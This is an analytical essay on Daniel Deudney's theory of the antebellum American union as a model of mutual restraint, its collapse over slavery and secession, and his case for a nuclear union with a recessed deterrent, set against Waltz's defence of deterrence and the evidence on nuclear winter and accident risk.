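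The president could call the militias into federal service, but he needed governors and ordinary militiamen to cooperate. In 1794 they cooperated, and nearly 13,000 men from four states marched into western Pennsylvania to put down a revolt against a tax on whiskey. But in 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias for a war with Britain that New England opposed. The militia system therefore gave the states something close to a veto over large-scale uses of force.

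The Constitution also limited what the federal government could do. In *The Federalist*, Madison called the federal powers "few and defined" and those of the states "numerous and indefinite" (reprinted in Hoover Institution 2024). The federal powers mostly concerned war, diplomacy and trade. States ran their own police and courts and decided whether to allow slavery. They recovered fugitives from justice through agreements with one another that Deudney finds "remarkably similar" to the treaties countries use today.

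Each state had two votes in the Senate regardless of its population. Madison described this as a way to preserve the states' "residual sovereignty". State legislatures chose the senators, and many claimed a right to tell them how to vote. Deudney notes that this right faded as political parties spread across state lines. Senators increasingly acted for their section, the North or the South, and the most important balance became the one between states with slavery and states without it.

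### Keeping the sections even

Congress admitted Vermont as a free state in 1791 and Kentucky as a slave state in 1792. According to The American Yawp's *The Sectional Crisis*, few people thought the pairing important at the time, but by 1820 Americans saw an even balance of free and slave states as a matter of national security.

Leaders of the slave states had begun to worry because the free states were growing faster. By 1819 free states had 105 seats in the House of Representatives and slave states had 81, even though the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it allotted seats. That year the House voted to admit Missouri only if it gradually ended slavery. The Senate, where the sections were nearly equal, blocked the condition. Under the compromise of 1820, Missouri entered with slavery and Maine entered without it, and Congress banned slavery from the rest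 of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′.

| Date | Free states | Slave states | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1820 | 11 | 11 | Alabama had just evened the count |
| End of 1821 | 12 | 12 | Maine and Missouri |
| Start of 1850 | 15 | 15 | Three more states on each side |
| End of 1850 | 16 | 15 | California |
| End of 1859 | 18 | 15 | Minnesota and Oregon |
| End of January 1861 | 19 | 15 | Kansas, though six slave states had already declared that they were leaving |

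Deudney follows the historian Frederick Jackson Turner in likening these compromises to European treaties. They also shared a treaty's weakness, because each new piece of land reopened the bargain. Green (2023) writes that "territories split the Union".

The war with Mexico from 1846 to 1848 did the most damage. The House voted to keep slavery out of any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate again refused. When California applied to join as a free state, no slave state was ready to pair with it. Congress admitted California in 1850, and in return the South got a much harsher law for recovering people who had escaped from slavery.

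The need for new slave states explains what the historian David Potter called the "supreme paradox" of these years. Northerners who believed in a strong American nation opposed expanding it, while Southerners who denied that it was a nation wanted to expand it in every direction. Some tried to do so privately. In 1856 William Walker, a Tennessean with a small army, made himself president of Nicaragua and legalised slavery there.

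In 1854 Congress dropped the 1820 line and let settlers in Kansas and Nebraska decide about slavery by vote. Armed men from both sections went to Kansas to win the vote. One historian counts 56 political killings there by 1861. That is a small number for a war, but the sections had begun to fight each other. Congress then admitted two free states in a row, Minnesota in 1858 and Oregon in 1859. In Deudney's view, this made the South's position in the Senate look irrecoverable unless the South could expand into the Caribbean.

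### Could a state leave?

The Constitution has no clause on secession. By the 1830s Americans held incompatible views on whether a state could leave the Union, which Deudney connects to their different ideas of sovereignty. Calhoun held that the people of each state had kept their sovereignty, which implied that a state could withdraw from the Union as a party withdraws from a broken contract. Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, held that sovereignty belonged to the majority of a single American people, so no state could take its citizens out. Deudney thinks both men had abandoned *The Federalist*'s idea of one sovereign people acting through divided bodies.

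Northerners as well as Southerners threatened to leave the union. In 1804, some New England politicians discussed a separate northern confederacy. Esparza (2023), in *Falsehoods of Statehood*, devotes a chapter to the "balance of power" inside the union in those decades.

In 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened to enforce them with troops, and the state began raising volunteers. Congress then passed one law authorising force and another lowering the tariff. South Carolina withdrew its declaration against the tariffs but, to save face, declared the force law void. The compromise prevented a war but did not settle whether Congress or a state had the final say on the validity of federal law.

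Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860 with about 40 percent of the vote. His party wanted to stop slavery from spreading, and he was not on the ballot in ten slave states. On 20 December South Carolina declared that it had left the Union, and six more states of the lower South followed by 1 February. President James Buchanan, in office until March, told Congress that states had no right to leave and that he had no power to make them stay. His position fairly described a union without a ruler, but it offered no way to resolve the crisis.

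Delegates from 21 states met in Washington in February 1861 to look for a compromise. Among other things, they proposed that the country acquire new territory only if majorities of both the free-state and the slave-state senators agreed. This was the kind of double veto that republican security theorists recommend. The Senate rejected the plan. In April Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, a federal post in Charleston harbour. When Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen, four more slave states joined the Confederacy rather than fight it.

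The federal army grew from about 16,000 men to about a million by the spring of 1865, and more than two million served in it at some point. For over a century historians put the dead on both sides at about 620,000, a figure that relied on guesswork for the Confederacy because many of its records were missing. In 2011 the historian J. David Hacker used census samples to estimate how many more men than usual had disappeared between 1860 and 1870, and arrived at about 750,000 deaths, with a range of 650,000 to 850,000.

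In 2024, Joan Barceló and three colleagues applied a similar method to the complete census records and estimated about 698,000 deaths in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. This is probably the best available figure, since the full records remove sampling error and show differences between states. About 13 percent of military-age white men in the Confederate states died, compared with about 5 percent in the Union. Neither method counts the deaths of women and children, or of the many people who died of disease after escaping from slavery.

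### Why it broke down

Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Causes of the Civil War* points out that the story of the war's causes depends on where a historian begins. It is about westward expansion if it starts with Missouri in 1819, and about whether states could leave the Union if it starts with Lincoln's election in 1860. Each version also has different implications for Deudney's theory.

If the Union collapsed because the sectional balance failed, the lesson is about how to design a union. The Union had 34 states by 1861, and Madison had expected such variety to keep any one majority from forming. But on slavery, the most important issue, the states had combined into two blocs. A balance between two blocs is fragile because any gain for one is a loss for the other, and this one also depended on matching every new free state with a slave state indefinitely. A better-designed union might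 give each bloc a fixed share of power, or have more than two blocs.

This explanation fits the timing well, but the South still had ways to protect slavery within the Union. A constitutional amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states. In early 1861 that meant 26 of 34, and only 19 were free states. The fifteen slave states could have blocked an amendment against slavery until the Union had 60 members. Alexander Stephens, soon to be vice-president of the Confederacy, told Georgia's legislators in November 1860 that Lincoln's opponents would control both houses of Congress. In March 1861 Congress even approved an amendment permanently protecting slavery in the states that had it, but the seven states that had left did not return.

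It would be a bigger problem for Deudney's theory if the union collapsed because it had never decided where sovereignty lay. Hobbes would say that the Americans had put off choosing a sovereign and had to choose one by war. In 1861 nobody had the recognised authority to settle the question peacefully. But it had been open since 1787, and Americans had avoided answering it for seventy years. A union can also put the answer in writing. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member leave after giving notice, and Britain left peacefully in 2020. The Constitution's silence on secession was a serious defect, which Deudney's later proposal for a nuclear union avoids by allowing withdrawal. But that silence does not explain why eleven states wanted to leave.

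The seceding states wanted to leave because of slavery. Mississippi's declaration of its reasons for leaving described its position as "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". South Carolina complained in its own declaration that Northern states were obstructing the return of runaways, so its grievance was partly that other states had too many rights. According to a New York Review of Books review of a study by the historian William Freehling, white Southerners would tolerate a union with free states only as long as they kept control of race. On this view, the balance in the Senate and arguments about sovereignty were both means of keeping that control.

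*Slavery was a hierarchy inside the member states, and the restraints between them protected it.* Slaveholders had the unchecked power over other people's bodies that Deudney's theory identifies as a threat to survival, and by 1860 they held nearly four million people, one in eight of the population. The federal government had too few powers to interfere, but it could and did help the slaveholders. The Constitution required free states to give up people who escaped and promised federal help against uprisings. When the abolitionist John Brown tried to start an uprising in Virginia in 1859, US Marines captured him.

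AEI's *Slavery, Equality, and the American Revolution* argues the opposite, that federalism also protected slavery's opponents. Northern states could abolish slavery at home, and an antislavery movement could grow there that a national government under Southern influence might have crushed. That movement produced the Republican Party and eventually the constitutional amendment that ended slavery. This is a good argument against a centralised state in 1800. But federalism's protection of the antislavery movement did not help people enslaved in Georgia until 1865, when an invading army freed them.

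*Republicanism within IR* criticises Deudney for treating slavery as a relic of an older society surviving in a liberal one. It argues that republics built their citizens' freedom partly on the domination of other people. Slavery's growth also counts against calling it a relic, since the number of enslaved people had grown more than fivefold since 1790 and slaveholders were looking for new land to take them to. Even if republican freedom does not always require victims, a union that restrains only the dealings between its members can leave millions of people inside them unprotected. If it sets standards for how members treat their own people, it needs a centre with more power to inspect and compel, which the design was supposed to avoid. *Farm Bloc Federalism* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from constitutional history, finding that Americans had less success when they used federalism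 to settle conflicts over slavery and race than when they used it for other disputes.

### How good is the evidence?

The Union's best result was peace among its members from 1789 to 1861. They had plenty to quarrel about, including borders, rivers and debts. In 1835 Ohio and the Michigan Territory both sent militiamen to a disputed strip around Toledo, and the only serious casualty was a sheriff's deputy who was stabbed. Bruscino observes that the great majority of disputes among American states have never led to war.

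It is difficult to say how much of this peace the Constitution produced. The Atlantic kept Europe's armies away, and the Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* adds that British naval power had already let the colonies get by with weak militias. The system performed badly when a strong enemy did arrive. In 1814 a British force of about 4,000 men scattered the militia outside Washington and burned the city's public buildings. A union that faced such enemies every decade would have needed a large army much sooner.

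The members were also unusually alike. They had the same official language, similar laws inherited from Britain and a habit of electing assemblies. The realist Hans Morgenthau therefore saw the founding as an event in the history of one nation, with no lesson for relations between nations. Deudney replies in his notes that if ethnic identity had caused the break with Britain, French Canadians would have rebelled and English colonists would have stayed loyal. This is a fair point about the break, but it does not show whether thirteen states with different languages and religions would have formed a union afterwards. Vermont is better evidence for him, because it governed itself independently for fourteen years and some of its leaders considered British protection or Swiss-style neutrality before it joined in 1791.

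Expansion is a further difficulty. Deudney writes that the huge frontier let Americans satisfy their hunger for land "through migration and purchase", without the popular imperialism of ancient Athens. His account leaves out the people who already lived there. France sold the United States its claim to Louisiana in 1803, but Native nations held most of the land. In the 1830s the federal government expelled about 80,000 Native people from the east, by the historian Claudio Saunt's count. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling. By 1838 soldiers were marching the Cherokee west, and perhaps 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

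The restraints the states placed on one another did not protect nations outside the union. The legal historian Ablavsky goes further, arguing that dividing sovereignty between the states and the federal government was itself a form of centralisation. Many kinds of authority had existed side by side before the Revolution, but afterwards Americans increasingly recognised only these two. Deudney partly concedes this when he suggests that Native peoples might have modernised their defences if expansion had been slower. Conquest also gave the states land to share, which probably helped hold the Union together until they could no longer agree on how to divide that land.

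### Did restraint end in hierarchy?

The Union survived only because one side forced the other to stay. To win, the federal government introduced conscription, an income tax and a national paper currency, and Lincoln had people jailed without trial. In 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that no state could leave on its own. Benedict (1988), in *Abraham Lincoln and Federalism*, accepts that the war was a turning point for American federalism in at least one sense, since a Southern victory would have broken the Union. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that Waltz was right that the union would either break up into separate states or become a single state, and that the war made it a single state.

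Two facts complicate that conclusion. First, Lincoln's army began as a coalition of loyal states whose governors raised most of its regiments, much as Deudney would expect the other members of a union to combine against one that broke the rules. Second, most of this army went home after the war. By the mid-1870s the regular army had fewer than 30,000 men, about the same share of the population as in 1860. Reilly calls the post-war country a true federation, though still a weak one. Black Southerners suffered from that weakness. After federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, white Southern governments took away their vote and tolerated lynching for generations.

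The central government kept its claim to final authority after the Civil War, so in Deudney's terms the states-union was over, even though the army was small again. *The Philadelphian system* concludes that the war ended the system and that the system's origins owed something to a particular time and place, though Deudney still thinks the case relevant today. He attributes the much stronger presidency of the twentieth century mainly to America's increasingly intense competition with the rest of the world. A union of the whole planet would have no such competition. But competition with outsiders does not explain the centralisation of 1861 to 1865, which came from a conflict among the members.

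Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphia System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that anyone could successfully apply the system internationally. That conclusion is too firm, because the collapse of one union cannot show that every such union will fail. In the American case, mutual restraint worked for seventy-two years among similar societies with weak neighbours, then failed over an issue that the union's rules had placed off limits. The civil war that followed killed about one American in 45, and the country was able to recover.

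## What nuclear weapons changed

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made the old problem of anarchy far more urgent. The United States could recover from the war that followed the failure of its union, but states that fight with nuclear weapons may not. His *nuclear-political question* is which "political arrangements are needed to preserve security (and liberty)" in the nuclear era. In the 2024 chapter, he sorts the answers into three schools. The repair school would change how states arm and plan, the reform school would stabilise deterrence through agreements between states, and the revolution school would change the political order itself.

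### Repair, reform and revolution

The repair school treats the bomb as one more new weapon. Its members expect states to respond by building better weapons, as they always have, and advise them to do so. They think simple deterrence is flawed because the enemy may doubt that any leader would burn its cities knowing that his own would be burned in return. In their view, a government therefore needs smaller nuclear options that it could believably use, and a way to limit the damage if war comes anyway. The American strategist Herman Kahn argued in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) that a war with 20 million American dead would be a very different disaster from one with 160 million.

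Craig describes a current version, in which better intelligence, new weapons and missile defences might give the United States reliable superiority over every other nuclear power. Repairers mostly distrust arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that disarmament campaigns put more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships. Deudney thinks this school has most influenced what nuclear states do.

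Reformers think that nobody can win a nuclear war and that governments should focus on preventing one. As the strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, deterrence requires weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, because a single old atomic bomb might destroy many modern bombers and missiles on the ground. Most reformers also worry about accidents, false alarms and crises that get out of hand, and want treaties to make them less likely. They would leave states and the anarchy between them in place. Political scientists often call the shift to deterrence "the nuclear revolution", but Deudney counts it as a moderate reform.

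The revolution school consists of the nuclear one-worldists, who think nuclear weapons have changed people's relationship with nature so much that the political order must change too. Its members want to eliminate the weapons as completely as possible but disagree about whether that requires a world state.

### Waltz's case for deterrence

Waltz belongs with the reformers, though he had less faith in arms control than most of them and welcomed a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that war becomes less likely as a state's expected losses grow relative to its possible gains. A country can attack a nuclear power and make small gains, but the closer it comes to a large victory, the more likely it is to be destroyed in retaliation, so it has little reason to attack.

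Waltz also argued that leaders take more care when the stakes are high. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 because they expected to win easily, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev drew back over Cuba in 1962. He thought deterrence removes an old cause of war, because a state that can deter attack doesn't need to conquer its neighbours' land to feel safe. He also thought invaders know that people defending their own country usually care more about the outcome than an invader does.

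Nuclear weapons make miscalculation less likely too. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, so governments had trouble judging who was ahead. An old missile can still destroy a city because it does not have to defeat newer missiles. A government therefore needs only enough surviving weapons to do terrible damage, and its opponents can easily see that it has them.

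In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, Waltz argued against abolishing nuclear weapons. Warheads are small and easy to hide, he reasoned, so any state might cheat, and each would have to cheat in case the others did. In the next serious crisis, countries would race to rebuild their arsenals. He thought abolition would remove the deterrent to a third world war. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, he also rejected the belief that Armageddon would necessarily follow if deterrence failed.

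The great powers fought two world wars in thirty years but have avoided full-scale war with one another since 1945. This record is a serious challenge to anyone who wants a new world order. Craig, who supports a world state, admits that dismantling the present system could bring on the war that its critics fear.

### Can a state still protect its people?

In *Nuclear Weapons and the Waning of the Real-State*, Deudney (1995) questioned whether the real-state mode of protection, with its massed and ready weapons, still works. In a paper for the World Government Research Network, he concludes that the nuclear revolution has made this mode obsolete.

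Nuclear missiles can pass over the defended borders that Herz called a state's hard shell, so a stronger army no longer gives people more protection. Building more weapons doesn't stop the missiles, and may frighten the other side into building more too. The government continues to arm as before, but its people stay alive only as long as foreign leaders choose not to fire. Hobbes held that subjects owe obedience only while their sovereign can protect them, so his own argument calls into question the state's claim to obedience.

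Waltz accepted the factual part of this argument. "Purely deterrent forces provide no defence," he wrote in 1981. He thought defence had become unnecessary, because an enemy that fears retaliation will not attack. Walt's *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* describes the same idea, that states can preserve their independence by threatening retaliation instead of guarding their borders.

Waltz and Deudney therefore disagree about whether deterring an enemy counts as protecting people. While deterrence works, it keeps people as safe as a wall would, but unlike a wall, it does not stop an attacker who is mad, misinformed or acting by mistake. If it fails, there can be nothing left to save, and retaliation would not help the people who were attacked. A 1954 estimate, cited by van Buuren in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, held that ten large hydrogen bombs would effectively destroy the United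 Kingdom.

A working missile defence would weaken Deudney's argument, and the repair school has hoped for one since the 1960s. The United States has long kept 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, but they could at best stop a small attack, and Russia has well over a thousand warheads ready for use. President Trump announced a much larger system, Golden Dome, in 2025, but an attacker can usually add missiles and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

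### One person's decision

In a 2023 interview, summarised in Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney on Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (2023), Deudney compared nuclear states to a family that fills its house with dynamite and authorises one person to blow it up. He calls this *nuclear despotism*. If missiles can arrive within minutes, a government that wants to retaliate before they land has no time to consult a legislature, so a president or prime minister decides. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls the result "thermonuclear monarchy". In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she says nuclear weapons put the population "completely outside the realm of overseeing our entry into war".

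Van Buuren examined how much of this power is unavoidable. A fast decision matters only for retaliation. In 1985, American officials expected to have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet invasion of Europe, which was enough time to consult some members of Congress. Even retaliation can often wait. Submarines at sea would survive an attack and could fire weeks later, and India plans to delay its retaliation.

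If a government waits to respond, a strike on the capital could kill everyone with authority to decide. Britain therefore gives each submarine a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the crew opens only after an attack. France appears to have arranged for power to pass to an unelected person whose identity is secret. As van Buuren observes, governments that want an elected leader to decide must act before that leader dies, which leaves no time to involve any other elected officials.

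Van Buuren concludes that governments could share the launch decision more widely if they accepted less certain retaliation. This weakens the claim that nuclear weapons make one-person command inevitable, but it supports Deudney's practical case, since slower weapons would allow more people to take part. Some of the problem would remain under any strategy, because nobody can recall a missile after launch and the foreigners it kills have no vote in the country that fired it.

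Congress has seldom tried to take back the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. According to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a congressional committee considered limits on that authority in November 2017, for the first time in more than forty years. Congress did not enact any. The bomb gave one official the means to kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone could object. In *Bomb Power*, reviewed on the Carnegie Endowment's site (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued more broadly that the bomb transformed the whole American presidency. That goes too far as an explanation of executive power, because Lincoln jailed people without trial long before 1945.

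### The early one-worldists

Between 1945 and about 1960, one-worldists dominated the debate over nuclear weapons. Many of them expected a nuclear war within years unless governments created a new world order. Most wanted a world state but disagreed about what kind.

James Burnham, a Trotskyist turned fierce anti-communist, supplied the version that Deudney calls imperial, in which the United States would use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. Like Burnham, Bertrand Russell was willing to start a war to prevent a later one. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that he once argued for war on the Soviet Union as the only way to get a world government in time, and finds "a perverse logic" in this.

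Maximal federalists wanted a complete democratic government for humanity. The best-known group was a committee led by Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago. In 1948 it published a draft world constitution that provided for a world legislature, a president, a separate body to control the armed forces and a tribune to defend minorities. Minimal federalists wanted a world state that held all the nuclear weapons, kept the peace and did nothing else. But a government with the only nuclear weapons could take on other powers whenever it liked, so limiting its duties would have given little protection.

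Morgenthau's position was tragic, in Deudney's phrase, because he thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt the loyalty to humanity that they now feel to nations. *The nuclear condition in the twenty-first century* (Beardsworth, Behr and Luke, 2019) recounts that in 1964 he wrote of a gap between how people thought about politics and the conditions the nuclear age had created.

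Other critics attacked deterrence more directly. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (van Munster and Sylvest 2014) groups Herz and Russell with the American writer Lewis Mumford and the German philosopher Günther Anders as "nuclear realists". They thought strategists had turned mass killing into a technical problem to manage, and that people first had to imagine what the weapons would do. Anders wrote that all men became exterminable with the death camps, and mankind as a whole with the hydrogen bomb.

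Plans for a world state stalled over fears of despotism. According to Deudney, their supporters proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. Deterrence then dominated the debate until the 1980s, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unexpectedly supported one-worldism. His advisers revised Marxism to put the interests of the whole human species, rather than those of the working class, first. This revision identified a group with a reason to demand change, which Deudney's own adaptation of Marx lacks, although humanity as a whole cannot organise as a class might.

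Ronald Reagan, who had joined anti-nuclear activism in Los Angeles in the 1940s, proved willing to negotiate. He and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986 and signed a treaty banning a class of missiles the next year. One-worldist ideas clearly influenced them, but the Soviet Union's weak economy also gave Gorbachev a strong reason to cut military spending. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

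### Has the case grown stronger?

Deudney gives six reasons for thinking that the case for nuclear one-worldism is stronger than it was in 1945: the damage that nuclear arsenals do to democracy, the effects of a nuclear war on the climate, near misses in past crises, accidents, the limits of human reason, and the danger that weapons will reach non-state groups.

The climate argument matters most, because it implies that a state could destroy itself by launching a nuclear attack even if its enemies never fired back. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that burning cities would fill the sky with soot. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years and cool the ground below. They called the result "nuclear winter". Deudney writes that research has shown that a major nuclear war would be "assured suicide", but in his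 passage on nuclear winter he cites two books from the 1980s and a 2009 history.

Later work supports part of this claim. In 2007 the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues used a modern climate model to study a full American-Russian war, which they assumed would produce 150 million tonnes of soot. They found that this much soot would cool the planet by 7 to 8°C. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others modelled the effect on food and estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after such a war, mostly from hunger, and more than 2 billion after a large war between India and Pakistan.

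Other scientists dispute how much soot would get that high. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated an Indian-Pakistani war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs and found little lasting cooling. Robock's group objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depended heavily on how much fuel a city contains.

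Real fires give mixed evidence about whether smoke from a nuclear war would reach the stratosphere. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells stayed low in 1991, but smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2020 rose into the stratosphere. The atomic bombings caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed every step from nuclear explosions to their effects on harvests and found large uncertainties. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027.

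The evidence is strong enough to take global famine seriously as a possible result of a large nuclear war, but not to justify the word "assured". Most of these findings fall well short of extinction. Even the 5 billion deaths in the 2022 study would leave more than a billion people alive. The Los Alamos result offers limited comfort, though, because it concerned a hundred small bombs, not the thousands of larger ones that Russia and the United States own.

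During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States did not know that the Soviet Union had placed dozens of short-range nuclear weapons on the island. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped small signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By later accounts, its exhausted captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Deudney credits "dumb luck" with averting war, whereas Waltz took the crisis as proof that nuclear weapons make leaders careful. Both can be right, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were careful but did not control everything their forces did.

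The accident record is more mixed than Deudney's summary suggests. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a single switch may have kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. The United States has since made its weapons safer and stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. An accidental nuclear explosion is therefore probably less likely now than in 1961.

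Militaries still make mistakes with their missiles. In 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear missiles across the country, and in 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. False alarms may be the greater danger. In 1979 a training programme made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and in 1983 reflected sunlight caused a Soviet satellite to report missile launches. Officers doubted both warnings before either side retaliated. Deudney is right that the Cold War was more dangerous than people knew, but this doesn't show that the danger is rising.

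His point about human reason concerns how leaders behave when they are tired, angry or misinformed. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* makes a similar complaint about Waltz's "rationalist fallacies". Waltz could answer that deterrence needs only fear, because a leader can see without careful calculation that an attack isn't worth losing the capital. That answer works for a deliberate attack, but not for a leader who wrongly believes that the enemy has already fired.

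The evidence on terrorism is weakest. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had looked for nuclear weapons, so the motive exists. Czech police seized nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994. But a simple bomb needs far more than that, and no group is known to have obtained enough. Deudney adds that the policing needed to stop such groups can erode civil rights even if no attack ever comes.

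### More than eighty years without nuclear war

In 1981 Waltz complained that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future." That happy past is now more than twice as long. He was wrong, however, to write later that states with nuclear weapons had never fought one another. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and about a thousand soldiers died when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days. But each of these conflicts stayed limited, which fits the weaker claim that nuclear-armed states avoid full-scale war with one another.

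Nuclear weapons may not be the only cause of the long peace between the great powers. In 1981 Waltz himself gave two causes, nuclear weapons and the existence of only two great powers. The second condition ended in 1991, and the great powers have still not gone to war with each other, which is some evidence for deterrence. Memories of the world wars and a growing sense that using a nuclear weapon is shameful may also have helped keep the peace.

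A larger problem is that a few decades of peace are weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are. The table uses the assumption that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
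| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 4 percent hard to believe. But it is only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as under 1 percent, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. Over a century, the lower risk adds up to about 10 percent and the higher to about 63 percent. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) makes the same point about Waltz's long debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, who expects organisations to make mistakes with nuclear weapons. Waltz has to be right every time, because a single failure would prove Sagan right.

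How much risk is acceptable also depends on whose lives count. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing 2023) discusses Joseph Nye's principle that people owe future generations a roughly equal chance of survival. Nye used it to defend a restrained form of deterrence, but the principle makes the last column of the table hard to accept for any risk above the lowest.

None of these figures shows that a different order would be safer. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, and those who started it had no threat of nuclear retaliation to restrain them. If abolishing nuclear weapons made another such war likely, accepting a yearly nuclear risk of 0.1 percent might be the better choice, but accepting a risk of 1 percent almost certainly would not be. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and Deudney's case for abandoning deterrence depends heavily on the answer.

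## A nuclear union that is not a world state

Deudney would keep some deterrence. In the 2024 chapter, he proposes a planetary union in which nobody has nuclear weapons ready to use, but members keep a guarded ability to rebuild them. An attacker would still have to fear retaliation, but it would come after a long delay instead of within minutes. The ban on ready weapons would also apply to the union's institutions, so nobody would hold the monopoly that minimal federalists wanted for a world state.

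Deudney calls the wider arrangement *whole earth security*. States would stop using areas outside their territory, such as the oceans and orbital space, for strategic weapons. They would also jointly regulate such weapons at every stage, from research to deployment.

The order in which states agreed to these limits would matter. Clearing the oceans would presumably remove missile submarines, the forces most likely to survive a surprise attack. If states gave them up but kept missiles in silos, each would have more reason to fire first. Deudney gives higher priority to a ban on all ballistic missiles, which would avoid this problem. Such a ban would leave bombers, which take hours to arrive and can turn back. But any country that launches satellites would still have rockets it could convert into missiles.

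### Four groups of measures

Every nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so Deudney puts control of these materials at the centre of the union. Members would inventory the world's entire stock, then stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium. The world's roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium would take up only about 100 cubic metres as solid metal, the volume of a large living room and less than the school gymnasium Deudney estimates.

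Such a small volume is also easy to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a bomb could take as little as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. An inventory covering 99 percent of the world's stock could therefore miss enough for about 1,200 bombs. When the US Department of Energy added up its plutonium for 1944 to 2009, it could not account for 2.4 tonnes, enough for 300 bombs. Measurement errors and plutonium stuck in pipes probably explain most of the gap, but a foreign inspector could not be sure of that.

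Inspectors have checked a former nuclear power's stock once, on a small scale, in South Africa. The country dismantled its six bombs around 1990 and opened its records, which the IAEA spent about two years checking. Iran shows how an inventory can fail. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the IAEA says it has lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, while Iran says war made inspections impossible.

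The next group of measures would slow the invention of new weapons. States would carry out weapons tests together or publish the results. They would also open their laboratories to one another, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged in 1950. Deudney's model is the Antarctic Treaty, which combines disarmament with open science and short-notice inspections. Antarctica was an easy case, because nobody had weapons there to give up. Publishing test results could also help a government or a cult build a bomb.

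Slower weapons would also leave time for shared decisions on their use, backed by matching constitutional limits and by courts that could try leaders. Such trials would require states to give up part of their leaders' legal immunity. But at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia, which have the three largest nuclear arsenals, pledged to uphold the immunity of state officials in international courts, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Vladimir Putin has been under an International Criminal Court arrest warrant since 2023.

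The last group consists of shared lessons, oaths and ceremonies, which Deudney includes because he worries that people forget about weapons they never see. He suggests that leaders occasionally watch a real nuclear explosion, which would violate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's ban on all nuclear explosions. Survivors can teach the same lesson instead. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) describes how Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima, told diplomats about the deaths of her sister and her sister's four-year-old child.

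### The recessed deterrent

Some fissile material would remain after states dismantled their weapons. They could give it to a global military guardian, burn it in reactors or bury it, but Deudney expects nuclear states to resist all three options. He prefers a *recessed deterrent*, in which members keep the means to rebuild weapons in isolated, fortified sites with anti-aircraft and missile defences. These sites would be alike, and members would monitor each other's sites.

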